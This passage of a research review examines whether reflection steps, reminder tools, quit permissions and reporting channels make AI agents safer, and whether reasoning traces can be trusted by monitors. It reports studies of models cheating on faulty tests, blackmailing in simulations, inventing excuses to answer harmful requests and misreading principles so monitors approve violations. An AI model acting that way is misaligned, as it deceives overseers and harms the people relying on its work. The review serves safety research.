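On this basis, the researchers proposed that moral self-correction is superficial, meaning that the instructions give the model a shortcut to a better-looking answer without helping it recognise the problem. They also found that the instructions barely moved the model's activations away from a direction associated with toxicity. This finding supports their proposal less strongly than the examples do, because a small change in activations can be enough to change an answer.

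#### Hints and reasons

The same study varied how specific the instruction was. Accuracy was 63.3% with a general instruction about what to avoid, 64.2% with a more specific one, and 100% with one that contained the right answer.

In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) compared a hint with a reason more directly. Their feedback to Mistral-7B either stated that the answer was unknown or explained why the remaining choices were biased. Accuracy was at least 99.7% with both types of feedback on all four kinds of bias tested, so neither had room to do better. The reason also revealed the answer, because ruling out both people left only "unknown".

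These experiments used only BBQ questions that give too little information to answer, so a model that replied "not answerable" to everything would score 100%. Safety tests that leave out harmless requests have the same problem. Adding BBQ questions where the text does identify the right person would show whether an instruction reduces bias or just makes the model noncommittal.

The 2025 study of discourse heuristics tested whether models that correct themselves can also identify what was wrong. After a successful correction, the model correctly answered a yes-or-no question about whether a group had been stereotyped only 63% to 67% of the time across three kinds of bias. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models on short passages about situations involving stereotypes. Leaving out the statement that a stereotype was present nearly always improved later corrections, while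 adding a fuller explanation of the stereotype usually made them worse than no training at all. Leaving out the recommended action also made corrections worse. The models seem to have learned which action to choose without needing to learn the reason for it.

Other results show that the content of the extra turns can matter a great deal. Liu, Mao and colleagues, in their work on convergence, gave a 7-billion-parameter model immoral instructions over the same series of rounds, and its activations moved towards toxicity instead of away from it. A single immoral instruction had this effect at once, even after several moral ones. The number of turns was the same, so the process alone cannot explain the difference. However, this test measured activations, not the text the model wrote.

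Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models*, trained small models to write a diagnosis before correcting a biased reply. The diagnosis listed the actions that the reply implied, their consequences and the moral principles involved. When three other models without this training were given these diagnoses, they corrected 89% to 94% of biased replies. They corrected 59% to 83% when the diagnosis came from ordinary step-by-step reasoning, from a model trained without reasoning, or from a search for offensive words.

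All of the models received a diagnosis and a chance to revise, so the content of the diagnosis must account for much of the gap. But the fuller diagnosis also includes a verdict on the reply, and this clearer hint that the reply was wrong could explain part of the improvement. Testing the models with only the verdict, and then with only the analysis, would show how much the analysis adds.

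## Tool calls that make an agent stop before acting

An agent can also decide when to reconsider, if it has a tool for doing so. Anthropic tried this in 2026, after discussing with scholars of neuroscience and character formation how people keep to their values under pressure. A mentor can serve as a kind of external conscience, and Anthropic wondered whether something similar would help a model. It gave Claude a tool to call during a task, which returned a short reminder of Claude's own ethical commitments.

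Claude tended to call the tool just before consequential actions, often noting its own conflict of interest. Misaligned behaviour became markedly less common on several internal evaluations when the tool was built into Claude's decision loop. The announcement, *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, does not name the evaluations or give rates or numbers of runs. Anthropic had not yet separated the effect of the reminder from the effect of the pause. It planned to share more results soon, but does not appear to have published any by early December 2026.

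### What a call adds besides the reminder

If the payments agent had such a tool, several things would change before it read any reminder. It would have an option besides paying or refusing. When making the call, it might write down its reason, for example that paying the invoice would help it meet a target, and so state its conflict of interest just before deciding. After thirty payments in a row, another payment is also a likely continuation, and calling a different tool would break that pattern.

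Stating an ethical conflict may not be enough to stop a model from doing harm. When Anthropic put 16 models from several developers into simulated scenarios where harmful acts served their goals, some acknowledged the ethical constraints and blackmailed someone anyway.

The tool's description is in the prompt from the start, so it can affect the agent even if the agent never calls the tool. Unused tools may also have contributed to the improvement in Anthropic's training experiment with useless tool definitions.

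### Why runs with a call look safer

Comparing runs in which the agent called the tool with runs in which it did not can make the tool look more effective than it is, because an agent that calls for a reminder has probably already noticed a problem. Suppose the payments agent notices the missing approval in 40 of 100 runs, and makes the bad transfer in 4 of those 40 and in 30 of the other 60. Suppose also that it has a tool that does nothing, and calls it exactly when it has noticed the problem. Then 10% of runs with a call end in a bad transfer, compared with 50% of runs without one, so the tool appears to prevent most of the harm even though it has no effect.

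The bias can also go the other way. If the agent calls the tool only when it is already very likely to make the transfer, a useful tool could look harmful.

Providing the tool in a random half of the runs, and comparing all runs that had it with all runs that did not, avoids the problem. In the example, both halves would have a rate of 34%. The disadvantage is that runs without a call dilute any real effect. If the tool can act only through calls, and the agent calls it in a share c of runs, then

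effect per call = (rate without the tool − rate with the tool) / c

For example, if the rate of bad transfers falls from 30% to 24% and the agent calls the tool in 30% of runs, each call prevents a bad transfer 20% of the time (6% divided by 30%). This calculation fails if the tool's description changes what the agent does in runs without a call.

Anthropic's main result seems to come from comparing Claude with and without the tool, which would avoid this selection problem. The observation that Claude called the tool at key moments is weaker evidence. It suggests Claude recognised those moments, but Claude might have behaved well without the call.

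### A tool that does nothing

Anthropic's "think" tool, introduced in March 2025, comes close to a pause without a reminder. Its definition, reproduced in Willison's *The "think" tool* (2025), has a single field in which the model writes a thought. According to its description, the tool will not obtain new information or change the database.

Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a tool for stopping to think before acting and tested it on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations in which an agent has to follow a company's rules. On the airline tasks, Claude succeeded 37.0% of the time without the tool and 57.0% with the tool and a prompt that gave examples of how to reason about customers' requests. Without those examples, the tool helped less, about as much as extended thinking did. On the retail tasks, where the rules are simpler, the tool alone raised the success rate from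 78.3% to 81.2%.

The largest gain therefore came when Anthropic also told Claude what to think about. But Anthropic didn't test the examples without the tool, so they might have helped just as much if Claude had reasoned outside it. The gain from the tool alone doesn't show the effect of pausing by itself, because Claude writes its reasoning in the call. A tool with no field for the thought would come closer to testing that.

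τ-bench measures whether the agent handles a request correctly under the rules, which is related to safety but does not count harmful actions. Anthropic now recommends extended thinking instead of the tool in most cases.

### A placebo tool

A tool's description can change what a model reports about itself even when the tool does nothing. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) asked four models to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, each time for a new reason. With each tool call, the model had to rate its discomfort from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

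In some runs, the model also had a tool described as clearing accumulated "processing strain" and returning the system to a neutral state. The tool only returned a message that the reset was complete. In the control runs, the extra tool was for checking the system's status. Szeider also combined the soothing description with a plainer reply, and a plainer description with the soothing reply. Each model did ten runs per condition. The table shows the average change in each model's rating from the call to the next one.

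| Model | Soothing description and reply | Soothing description only | Soothing reply only | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.49 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | −1.14 | −0.90 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −1.65 | −1.61 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −1.59 | −0.63 | −0.57 |

No run succeeded at the task, yet all four models reported less discomfort after using the soothing tool. The description alone produced the full effect, but the plainer texts still mentioned a reset, so the test does not fully separate the description from the reply.

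The models chose when to call the tools, so the selection problem arises again. If a model calls the soothing tool when its rating is at a peak, the next rating will tend to be lower whatever the tool does. Szeider responds that models also chose when to call the status tool, and their ratings fell much less after those calls. This only partly addresses the problem, because the soothing tool's description recommended it for moments of strain, and models may therefore have called it nearer to their peaks.

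Szeider then told the models to rate only their progress on the task and to treat the talk of strain as cosmetic. Gemini and Grok still reported relief, and Opus never called the tool. Szeider offers two explanations for the original effect. The models may have written whatever fit the description, or the description may have changed something inside them that they reported accurately, as a sugar pill can reduce a patient's pain.

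None of these runs measured misbehaviour, so they do not show that a placebo would make an agent safer. They do suggest caution about the conflicts of interest that Claude mentioned. If the reminder tool's description recommended using it for such conflicts, the description itself might have prompted Claude to mention one. A tool called "ethics reminder" would also remind the agent of ethics even if it returned no text.

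### Permission to quit

Some researchers have given agents the option to quit a task, to test whether this helps. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 tasks in ToolEmu, where a language model simulates tools such as a bank account or a smart lock and creates situations meant to make the agent fail. The user means no harm but leaves out important information. In one task, the user asks the agent to send an entire Bitcoin balance to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

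Some agents only had permission to quit whenever they wanted, while others also had detailed instructions on when to quit, such as when they could not rule out negative consequences. Another model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Permission alone raised the average safety score by 0.17 and the detailed instructions raised it by 0.40, with almost no change in helpfulness. Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score rose from 1.01 to 1.46 with permission alone, when it quit 34% of the tasks, and to 2.22 with the instructions, when it quit 72%.

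In the Bitcoin task, an agent that was allowed to quit but not told when to do so noticed that there were two addresses and sent the money to one of them anyway, reasoning that it had to finish the task to be helpful. Bonagiri and colleagues call this a "compulsion to act" and conclude that agents need to be told when to quit.

Agents without permission to quit could already do the equivalent by ending with a final answer that explained why they could not continue. The benefit of bare permission therefore probably came from the words in the prompt. Llama 3.3 70B's safety score rose from 0.27 to 0.37 with bare permission even though it never quit, which could be chance or an effect of the wording.

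The study did not test the detailed warnings without also mentioning quitting, so the warnings alone might have led agents to ask for clarification. Every task also contained a hidden risk, so the small loss of helpfulness does not show how often the same instructions would make an agent abandon ordinary work.

### A way to report the problem

In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave eight models nine programming problems with faulty tests, some of which rejected correct solutions. An agent could cheat by writing the expected outputs straight into its program or by editing the tests. To separate the effect of a tool from the effect of instructions, Gomez varied whether the agent had a tool for reporting problems to an independent authority and whether it had a written policy against cheating. Each of the four combinations had 360 runs.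 The table shows how often the agents cheated.

| | No policy | Written policy |
|---|---|---|
| No reporting tool | 23.6% | 9.7% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% | 5.3% |

The tool lowered the cheating rate by 8.6 percentage points without the written policy and by 4.4 points with it. It roughly halved the odds of cheating in both cases, so it evidently added something to the policy. However, the policy alone had a larger effect than the tool alone. A brief instruction against cheating in the prompt, with neither the tool nor the policy, did about as well as the tool alone. The rate was 16.9% with the instruction and 15.0% with the tool, a difference that could easily be chance.

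Extra computation does not seem to explain the result. The combination of tool and policy prevented the most cheating, but Gomez detected no increase in cost over runs with neither. The policy alone raised costs by 14%. Cost is only a rough measure of how much a model writes, but if longer deliberation had produced the benefit, the most effective condition should have been more expensive. The agents solved about as many problems with both measures (52.5%) as with neither (50.6%), so they were not simply giving up.

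The effects varied by model. Claude Fable 5 stopped cheating when given only the tool, while Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated slightly more often with either the tool or the policy alone and less often with both. Each model had only 45 runs per condition, so some of this variation may be due to chance.

Gomez also found that 98.7% of reports came from runs without cheating. Alone, that figure has the selection problem described above, because an agent that reports a faulty test might not have cheated anyway. The comparison between conditions is much better evidence, but it cannot show why the tool helped, because no condition included a useless tool, such as one for leaving comments that nobody would read. Offering a tool for reporting faults also suggests to the agent that the tests may be faulty.

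An earlier experiment by Gomez, on ten models in a blackmail scenario, found a larger effect. An escalation channel and an accompanying policy reduced the rate of harmful actions from 38.7% to 1.2%, but the experiment did not separate their effects. Reporting also lets an agent take its problem to someone else, whereas Anthropic's tool leaves Claude with the same choice as before. These results may therefore overstate how much an extra option adds to a reminder.

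### Asking for a signal or receiving it unasked

The effect of information can depend on whether the agent asked for it. *PaaT* (2026), a study listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a tool that gives an agent readings from probes of its own activations, including how confident it is and how likely it is to refuse. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, compliance fell when the agent could request the readings, but could rise when the software inserted the same readings without a request.

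If the same signal had opposite effects when agents asked for it and when it was inserted, its meaning cannot be the whole explanation. But asking also changes when the signal arrives. An agent may ask for a reading when it faces a difficult choice, while an inserted reading may arrive during a routine step. An agent might even treat a reading that refusal is unlikely as permission to continue. The study's abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and mentions no test with random readings. Such a test would show whether the agents used the information or benefited from asking.

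*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) tested reminders that the model had not asked for. The researchers trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution, then rewarded it for breaking the constitution by answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The constitution slowed this training, but by the end the model answered such requests about as often as a version that had never learned the constitution.

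The researchers then tried reminding the model of the constitution, either by putting it in the developer's instructions or by starting the model's reasoning with a reminder of it. Neither method brought the rate of harmful answers close to what it was before the model was rewarded for giving them.

The model's reasoning suggests why the reminders were not enough. Before 92% of its harmful answers, the model argued that its rules did not apply, in one case because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". Reminding a model of a rule does little if the model accepts the rule but denies that it covers the request. Claude had not been rewarded for breaking its rules in this way, so reminders could work better on it.

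### An experiment to separate the reminder from the pause

An experiment with the payments agent could separate most of these effects. The agent would need a reason to make bad transfers, such as a target for clearing the backlog. The experiment would have six arms, all with the same invoices. In one arm, the agent would have no tool. In four others, the tool would return nothing, a neutral text (such as the office's opening hours), a reminder written for another agent (such as a medical assistant's duty of confidentiality), or the agent's own reminder. In the last arm, the software would insert the agent's own reminder without a call. All the texts should be the same length.

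| Comparison | What a difference would measure |
|---|---|
| No tool, and a tool that returns nothing | The effect of offering the tool, describing it and calling it |
| Nothing returned, and neutral text | The effect of getting any text back |
| Neutral text, and another agent's reminder | The effect of ethical language in general |
| Another agent's reminder, and the agent's own | The effect of commitments that apply to this agent and task |
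| Own reminder inserted, and own reminder requested | The effect of asking |

If the tool that returned nothing prevented as many bad transfers as the agent's own reminder, the reminder's text would be unnecessary. If only the reminder helped, the pause alone would not be enough.

Szeider's results suggest that every version of the tool should have the same name and description, with no mention of ethics. An instruction such as "Call this before an action you cannot undo" might work. But this instruction itself tells the agent to watch for irreversible actions, so another arm of the experiment should include it in the prompt without providing a tool. The call should have no field for a written thought, and the software should block any text just before the call. Restoring the field and asking the agent to name its conflict of interest would show whether naming it helps.

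The four kinds of reply can be compared more precisely by running the agent until it calls the tool, copying the run at that point and giving each copy a different reply. Each reply is then tested on the same set of runs. This also takes far fewer runs. Suppose the agent calls the tool in 30% of runs, and its own reminder lowers the rate of bad transfers after a call from 30% to 10%, compared with no reply. Across all runs, the rate falls only from 30% to 24%, a difference that takes about 850 runs per arm to detect reliably. If the runs are copied at the call, about 60 copies per reply would be enough, and roughly 200 runs would supply them.

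The experimenter can also use a copy to test the inserted reminder, by going back to the moment just before the call and inserting the reminder as a message from the software. The timing is then the same, and the only difference is that the agent didn't request the reminder. Inserting the reminder at random moments in other copies would show how much the timing matters, which could help explain the result in *PaaT*.

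Every arm should include valid invoices as well, to check for over-refusal.

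## What each result means for trusting safety that rests on reasoning

If the payments agent makes fewer bad transfers when it writes a reflection first, how far the company can trust that gain depends on what else would have produced it.

| Finding | Can reading the trace verify the gain? | Should it carry over to new situations? | Would a cheaper step do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler works as well | No | Unknown until tested | Yes, filler that the software inserts |
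| Borrowed safety reasoning works, filler does not | Only that cautious text was there | Where general caution is the right response | Yes, a fixed paragraph |
| Only the model's own reasoning about the case works | Partly, since the stated reasons may be incomplete | Most likely of the four | Only if a simple rule can check the same facts |
| The model just refuses more | No | Yes, and so will the extra refusals of harmless requests | Yes, a lower cut-off for refusing |

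If filler works as well as the reflection, the company's software can insert it, so the model processes the filler all at once instead of writing it token by token. The company should repeat the test after every change of model or prompt, because filler that helps in one setting can hurt in another. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Qwen3.5-397B solved 90.6% of multiplication problems without filler. Adding Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5 points, while adding lists of animals or fruits cut it to almost nothing as the model stopped following the answer format.

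If reasoning borrowed from another payment makes the agent safer but filler does not, cautious text is enough to produce the gain. Someone reading the log could confirm that the text was there, but not that the agent applied it to this invoice. The gain would probably disappear when the danger is in a detail, such as an account number with one wrong digit. A replacement that takes less compute would also need the right content. When Kim and Kim added "Let's think step by step" to their test prompts, models trained on refusal statements still refused far more harmless requests than models trained on rationales alone. Borrowed text can also pass on mistakes. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026), a study of models that answer from one another's traces, warns that a stronger model's errors may spread to weaker ones.

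If only the agent's own reasoning makes it safer, its reasons are worth reading. An agent that stops a payment because an approval is missing should also stop one to a new supplier, as long as it still notices the missing approval. But if the useful reflections nearly always amount to checking the approval field, ordinary software can do that before every payment.

Mendi and Bent give an example of a mere shift in the cut-off. After further training, their conversation agent missed 39.5% of the moments when it should have spoken, down from 57.9%, but it spoke at 32.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, up from 23.2%. Its AUROC, which measures how well it told the two kinds of moment apart, barely changed, from 0.637 to 0.640. Such a shift can be worthwhile if a bad transfer costs far more than a delayed invoice, but the company can get it without a page of reasoning.

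### Faithful, necessary and predictive

People often confuse three properties of a reasoning trace. A trace is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. It is causally necessary if removing or changing it would change the answer. It is predictive if a reader can use it to tell what the model will do.

The payments agent's reflection could predict its action, state its real reason, or be necessary for its decision without doing the other two. For example, the agent might hold an invoice because the amount is unusually large, but write that it is holding the payment because the account is new. If it would have held the invoice without reflecting, the reflection predicts the action perfectly but gives the wrong reason and has no influence. A row of dots might instead give the agent the computation it needs to connect a new account with an empty approval field, though a reader could learn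 neither the reason nor the outcome from the dots. Or the agent might settle a close case at once and then accurately list the considerations on each side, without saying which side won. That list is faithful as far as it goes, but the agent did not need it to decide, and a reader could not guess the decision from it.

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) break faithfulness down further, with necessity as one part. They write P for the prompt, C for the trace and A for the answer.

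- A trace is sufficient if H(A | C), the uncertainty about the answer given the trace, is low.
- It is complete if I(P; A | C) is close to zero, so that someone who has the trace learns nothing more about the answer from the prompt.
- It is necessary if changing C changes A.

Jia and colleagues point out that reading transcripts can't establish whether a reasoning trace is necessary, because that takes an intervention. Their comparison of two models shows that necessity is hard to measure. On questions where a hint had changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%, yet blocking access to the trace shifted Qwen's answers less. The researchers treat this as a flaw in that measure of necessity and prefer one based on gradients, which ranked the models as they expected. But Qwen may have needed its trace less even though it acknowledged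 the hint more often.

Text can also determine an outcome without giving a reason for it. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) sampled five traces for each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, and five answers from each trace. In all four models, answers from the same trace varied much less than answers to the same prompt. Ri and colleagues did not make this comparison between traces, which shows that what a model happens to write affects whether it refuses.

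On the prompts where the choice of trace mattered most, the first sentence of the trace often settled the outcome in a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and sentences with almost the same meaning had opposite effects. Given a request about identity theft, the model complied nearly fully, scoring 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1, when the trace opened with it "trying to figure out" how someone might do it. When the opening said "someone is asking me" how to do it, the model refused in all 15 runs. Another model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 reacted similarly. Someone who had learned the pattern could predict the outcome, but neither sentence contains an argument for complying or refusing.

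Whether a trace is predictive also depends on the reader. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, asked a jury of three language models to grade a model's analyses of possible security flaws in code. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. It graded 42% of the analyses correctly, but marking every analysis as correct would have scored 53%. Two human graders agreed with each other moderately well, so the jury probably missed evidence that was there.

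In a second test, a monitor judged whether a false appeal to an expert had changed a model's answer. It was right in all 22 cases, but so was a rule based only on the final answer. The monitor's perfect score is therefore not evidence that the reasoning traces were faithful, or even that the monitor needed them.

### The case for monitoring traces

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect that monitors will catch misbehaviour by reading reasoning traces. Some tasks take so many steps in sequence that a model has to write down its working. Models also tend to think out loud even when they don't have to. Some models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their training, or explained that they were transferring money because a website had told them to.

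Emmons and colleagues developed the argument about hard tasks in 2025. They attributed earlier monitoring failures to tasks that models could do without a written reasoning trace, as *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) explains. On such tasks, the trace can rationalise an answer the model already has. When a model cannot reach the answer without writing, it has to put its steps where a monitor can read them, and monitors caught nearly everything in the experiments by Emmons and colleagues.

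This argument for monitoring is strongest when the wrongdoing is elaborate, such as a fraud that the payments agent plans over many steps. Sending one payment to an unapproved account takes hardly any planning, so in that case the company depends on the agent's habit of thinking out loud. Korbak and colleagues accept that some of the most serious harms may not require difficult reasoning, and that a harmless-looking trace is not strong evidence of safety when the model could do the task without writing out its reasoning. They recommend monitoring as one layer among several. Even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful if the software can easily get another response from the model.

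Bürger and colleagues tested whether necessity is enough to make a trace reliable. They gave models medical diagnoses and other problems with many possible answers, and kept those where the model had less than a 1% chance of the right answer without reasoning. They then deleted one fact at a time from the prompt, such as the patient's sex. If the model answers correctly at rate p₁ with the fact and p₀ without it, the fact influenced at least this share of the correct answers:

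R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

For example, if a model is right 50% of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it does not, that information influenced at least a fifth of its correct answers, so at least a fifth of the reasoning traces behind those answers should use the patient's sex.

On a thyroid diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of Qwen3-8B's correct answers, and an entry about the hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The model's reasoning traces almost never acknowledged either influence. To check whether these facts had bypassed the reasoning, the researchers took traces written without the fact and added it back only at the point where the answer had settled. This reproduced about 7% of the effect of sex and 14% of the effect of the thyroxine entry, so the facts had acted mostly by changing the course of the reasoning.

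These were harmless tasks, and the largest model had 31 billion parameters. The score doesn't penalize overclaiming, so a model that called every fact influential would get a perfect score. Even so, the results are strong evidence that a model can need its trace to reach an answer and still leave out something that influenced that answer. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to become reliable when a model must spend many consecutive steps on what the monitor is meant to detect. The experiments by Emmons and colleagues very likely required this. A planned fraud might too, but a slight bias towards invoices from familiar suppliers would not.

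### Whether an omission makes a trace unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that a trace is a compressed account that can leave things out without being false. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and studied the cases where a model switched to the hinted answer. In three small models, at least 80% of the traces in these cases did not acknowledge the hint. All of those traces count as unfaithful under the usual test. But replacing them with three dots often changed the answer, in up to 60% of cases for one model, so many of the traces had contributed to the answer.

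They also measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the trace. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

- direct effect = p(hinted prompt, original trace) − p(original prompt, original trace)
- effect through the trace = p(original prompt, trace written with the hint) − p(original prompt, original trace)

The professor's opinion had a significant effect on answers through the trace for every small model and every set of questions, even though the traces did not acknowledge the professor. This is good evidence that the traces influenced the answers. It is less reassuring for a monitor, because the result would be the same if a model used its trace to argue for the professor's answer while hiding where the idea came from.

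Another of their arguments is weaker. They take it as a sign that the traces are incomplete rather than unfaithful that the chance of at least one acknowledging the hint grows as the model writes more of them. For one Gemma model, it came close to 90% with 16 traces. But this chance must grow if any of the traces acknowledge the hint at all. If each did so independently 13% of the time, at least one of 16 would do so 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶), but a monitor that reads a single trace would still miss the hint 87% of the time. For hints given as metadata or black squares, extra traces made little difference in the small models.

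The language model that judged whether traces acknowledged the hint was also unreliable, finding only 31% of the real acknowledgements. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated the dots test on traces that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

They are right that failing to mention a hint does not prove a trace unfaithful. But for the payments company, what a trace omits matters more than whether it counts as faithful. If a reflection leaves out the fact that paying the invoice would help the agent meet its target, the monitor lacks the information it most needs, even if everything else in the reflection is true.

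### A real gain with nothing to check

Suppose bad transfers fall from 30% to 10% with the reflection and to 11% with dots in its place. The agent is much safer with either, so removing the step would be a mistake. But a reviewer who approves a payment because the reflection sounds sensible is relying on text that added almost nothing to the agent's safety. The bad transfers that remain may come with reflections that sound just as sensible. In the honesty experiment by Yuan and colleagues, the rater that read the reasoning missed nearly half of the deceptive recommendations.

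The company can still verify this kind of gain by counting transfers. It needs test invoices like the ones the agent will receive, including some that an attacker might send. It might also monitor the model's activations. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* reports that probes could partly recover the right answer from activations at the filler tokens, and suggests that such probes could detect computation that doesn't show in the text.

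Reading the reflections would still have some use. If the agent writes that it will pay an unapproved account to meet its target, the software should stop the payment, whatever makes the agent safer on average. A reflection without such a sentence is much weaker evidence that a payment is safe.

### When the reasoning leads a model astray

If the content of a model's reasoning strongly affects what it does, bad reasons can lead it to send a payment that good reasons could have stopped. The model can produce bad reasons itself, without an attacker. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested open models that had learned to reason from mathematics, science or code. These models complied with 60% to 95% of 313 harmful requests, while the models they were built from complied with less than 5%. Depending on the model, 20% to 60% of the harmful answers followed a reasoning trace in which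 the model made an excuse for the request. One model, asked how to steal customers' card details, assumed that the user was a security professional testing defences. In more than 85% of the traces with excuses, the model had also recognised that the request was harmful.

The excuses seem to have had some influence. When Yong and Bach strengthened the activations associated with harmfulness right after an excuse, refusals returned. But in the model they studied most closely, the activations already favoured compliance at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any excuse. The earlier training had evidently also made the model more compliant in some other way. Adding only 50 examples of safety reasoning to the training data raised its refusal rate above 95%.

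Bad reasoning can mislead the monitor too. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained versions of Llama 3 8B to favour one kind of choice, such as an immediate payoff over a larger one later. They then gave each version written principles that required the opposite. As training went on, the models broke the principles more often and increasingly misinterpreted them to justify doing so.

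The monitor, an untrained copy of Llama 3 8B, caught some violations when it saw only the answer but approved the same answers after reading the reasoning. This happened more often as training continued. A more capable monitor made this mistake in at most 2 of 60 cases. The count of these mistakes leaves out any violations that the reasoning helped the small monitor catch, so it does not show that the small monitor would do better overall without the reasoning.

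Howe and Carroll point out that these traces may be faithful. A trace could record the model's reasoning exactly and still mislead, because the model was reasoning towards a conclusion it already favoured. The payments company could guard against this by running two checks, one given only the invoice and the proposed transfer and the other also given the reflection, and having a person review the payment if the results differ.

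### What a developer should report

A developer who credits reasoning with a safety gain should report the ASR and the ORR for every arm of the experiment. The arms should include neutral text of matched length, preferably in two or more versions, and reasoning taken from other cases, some ending in refusal and some in compliance. Without these arms, the developer can say that the model is safer when it reasons, but not that the content of the reasoning causes the gain.

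Each difference also needs a measure of uncertainty, especially when the developer wants to claim that two arms are equal. In the example with 10% bad transfers after reflection and 11% after dots, 200 runs per arm would give a standard error of 3.1 points and a 95% interval for the content effect of about −5 to 7 points. The content could therefore still account for a third of the 20-point gain. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either way would take about 1,900 runs per arm.

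If the gain comes from training, the developer should also repeat the training, because Mendi and Bent found larger differences between runs with the same reward than between two different rewards. One of those rewards gave the model a bonus when cutting its reasoning short changed its decision. This should have made the model rely more on what it wrote, but that reliance did not measurably increase. They suggest the model could earn the bonus by depending on having a reasoning trace, whatever it said, so a developer who rewards reliance on reasoning needs a filler control during training as well.

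Korbak and colleagues want developers to test how well monitors can use a model's traces, publish the results with the tests' methods and limitations, and consider those results when deciding whether to release the model. Li and colleagues propose attaching a short "licensing statement" to each claim about a trace. The statement names the property claimed and the text or activations examined, and marks each step of the inference as supported, unsupported or assumed. A single unsupported step rules out the conclusion, while an assumed step makes it conditional.

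Suppose the payments company runs all these arms and finds that only the agent's own reasoning prevents bad transfers. It could then state that the content of the reflections makes the agent safer on invoices like those it tested. If it has not tested whether its reviewers can spot a bad payment from the log, it can make that claim only conditionally. If the agent's payment target affects its decisions but the reflections omit the target, the company should not present the log as a full account of why the agent paid.
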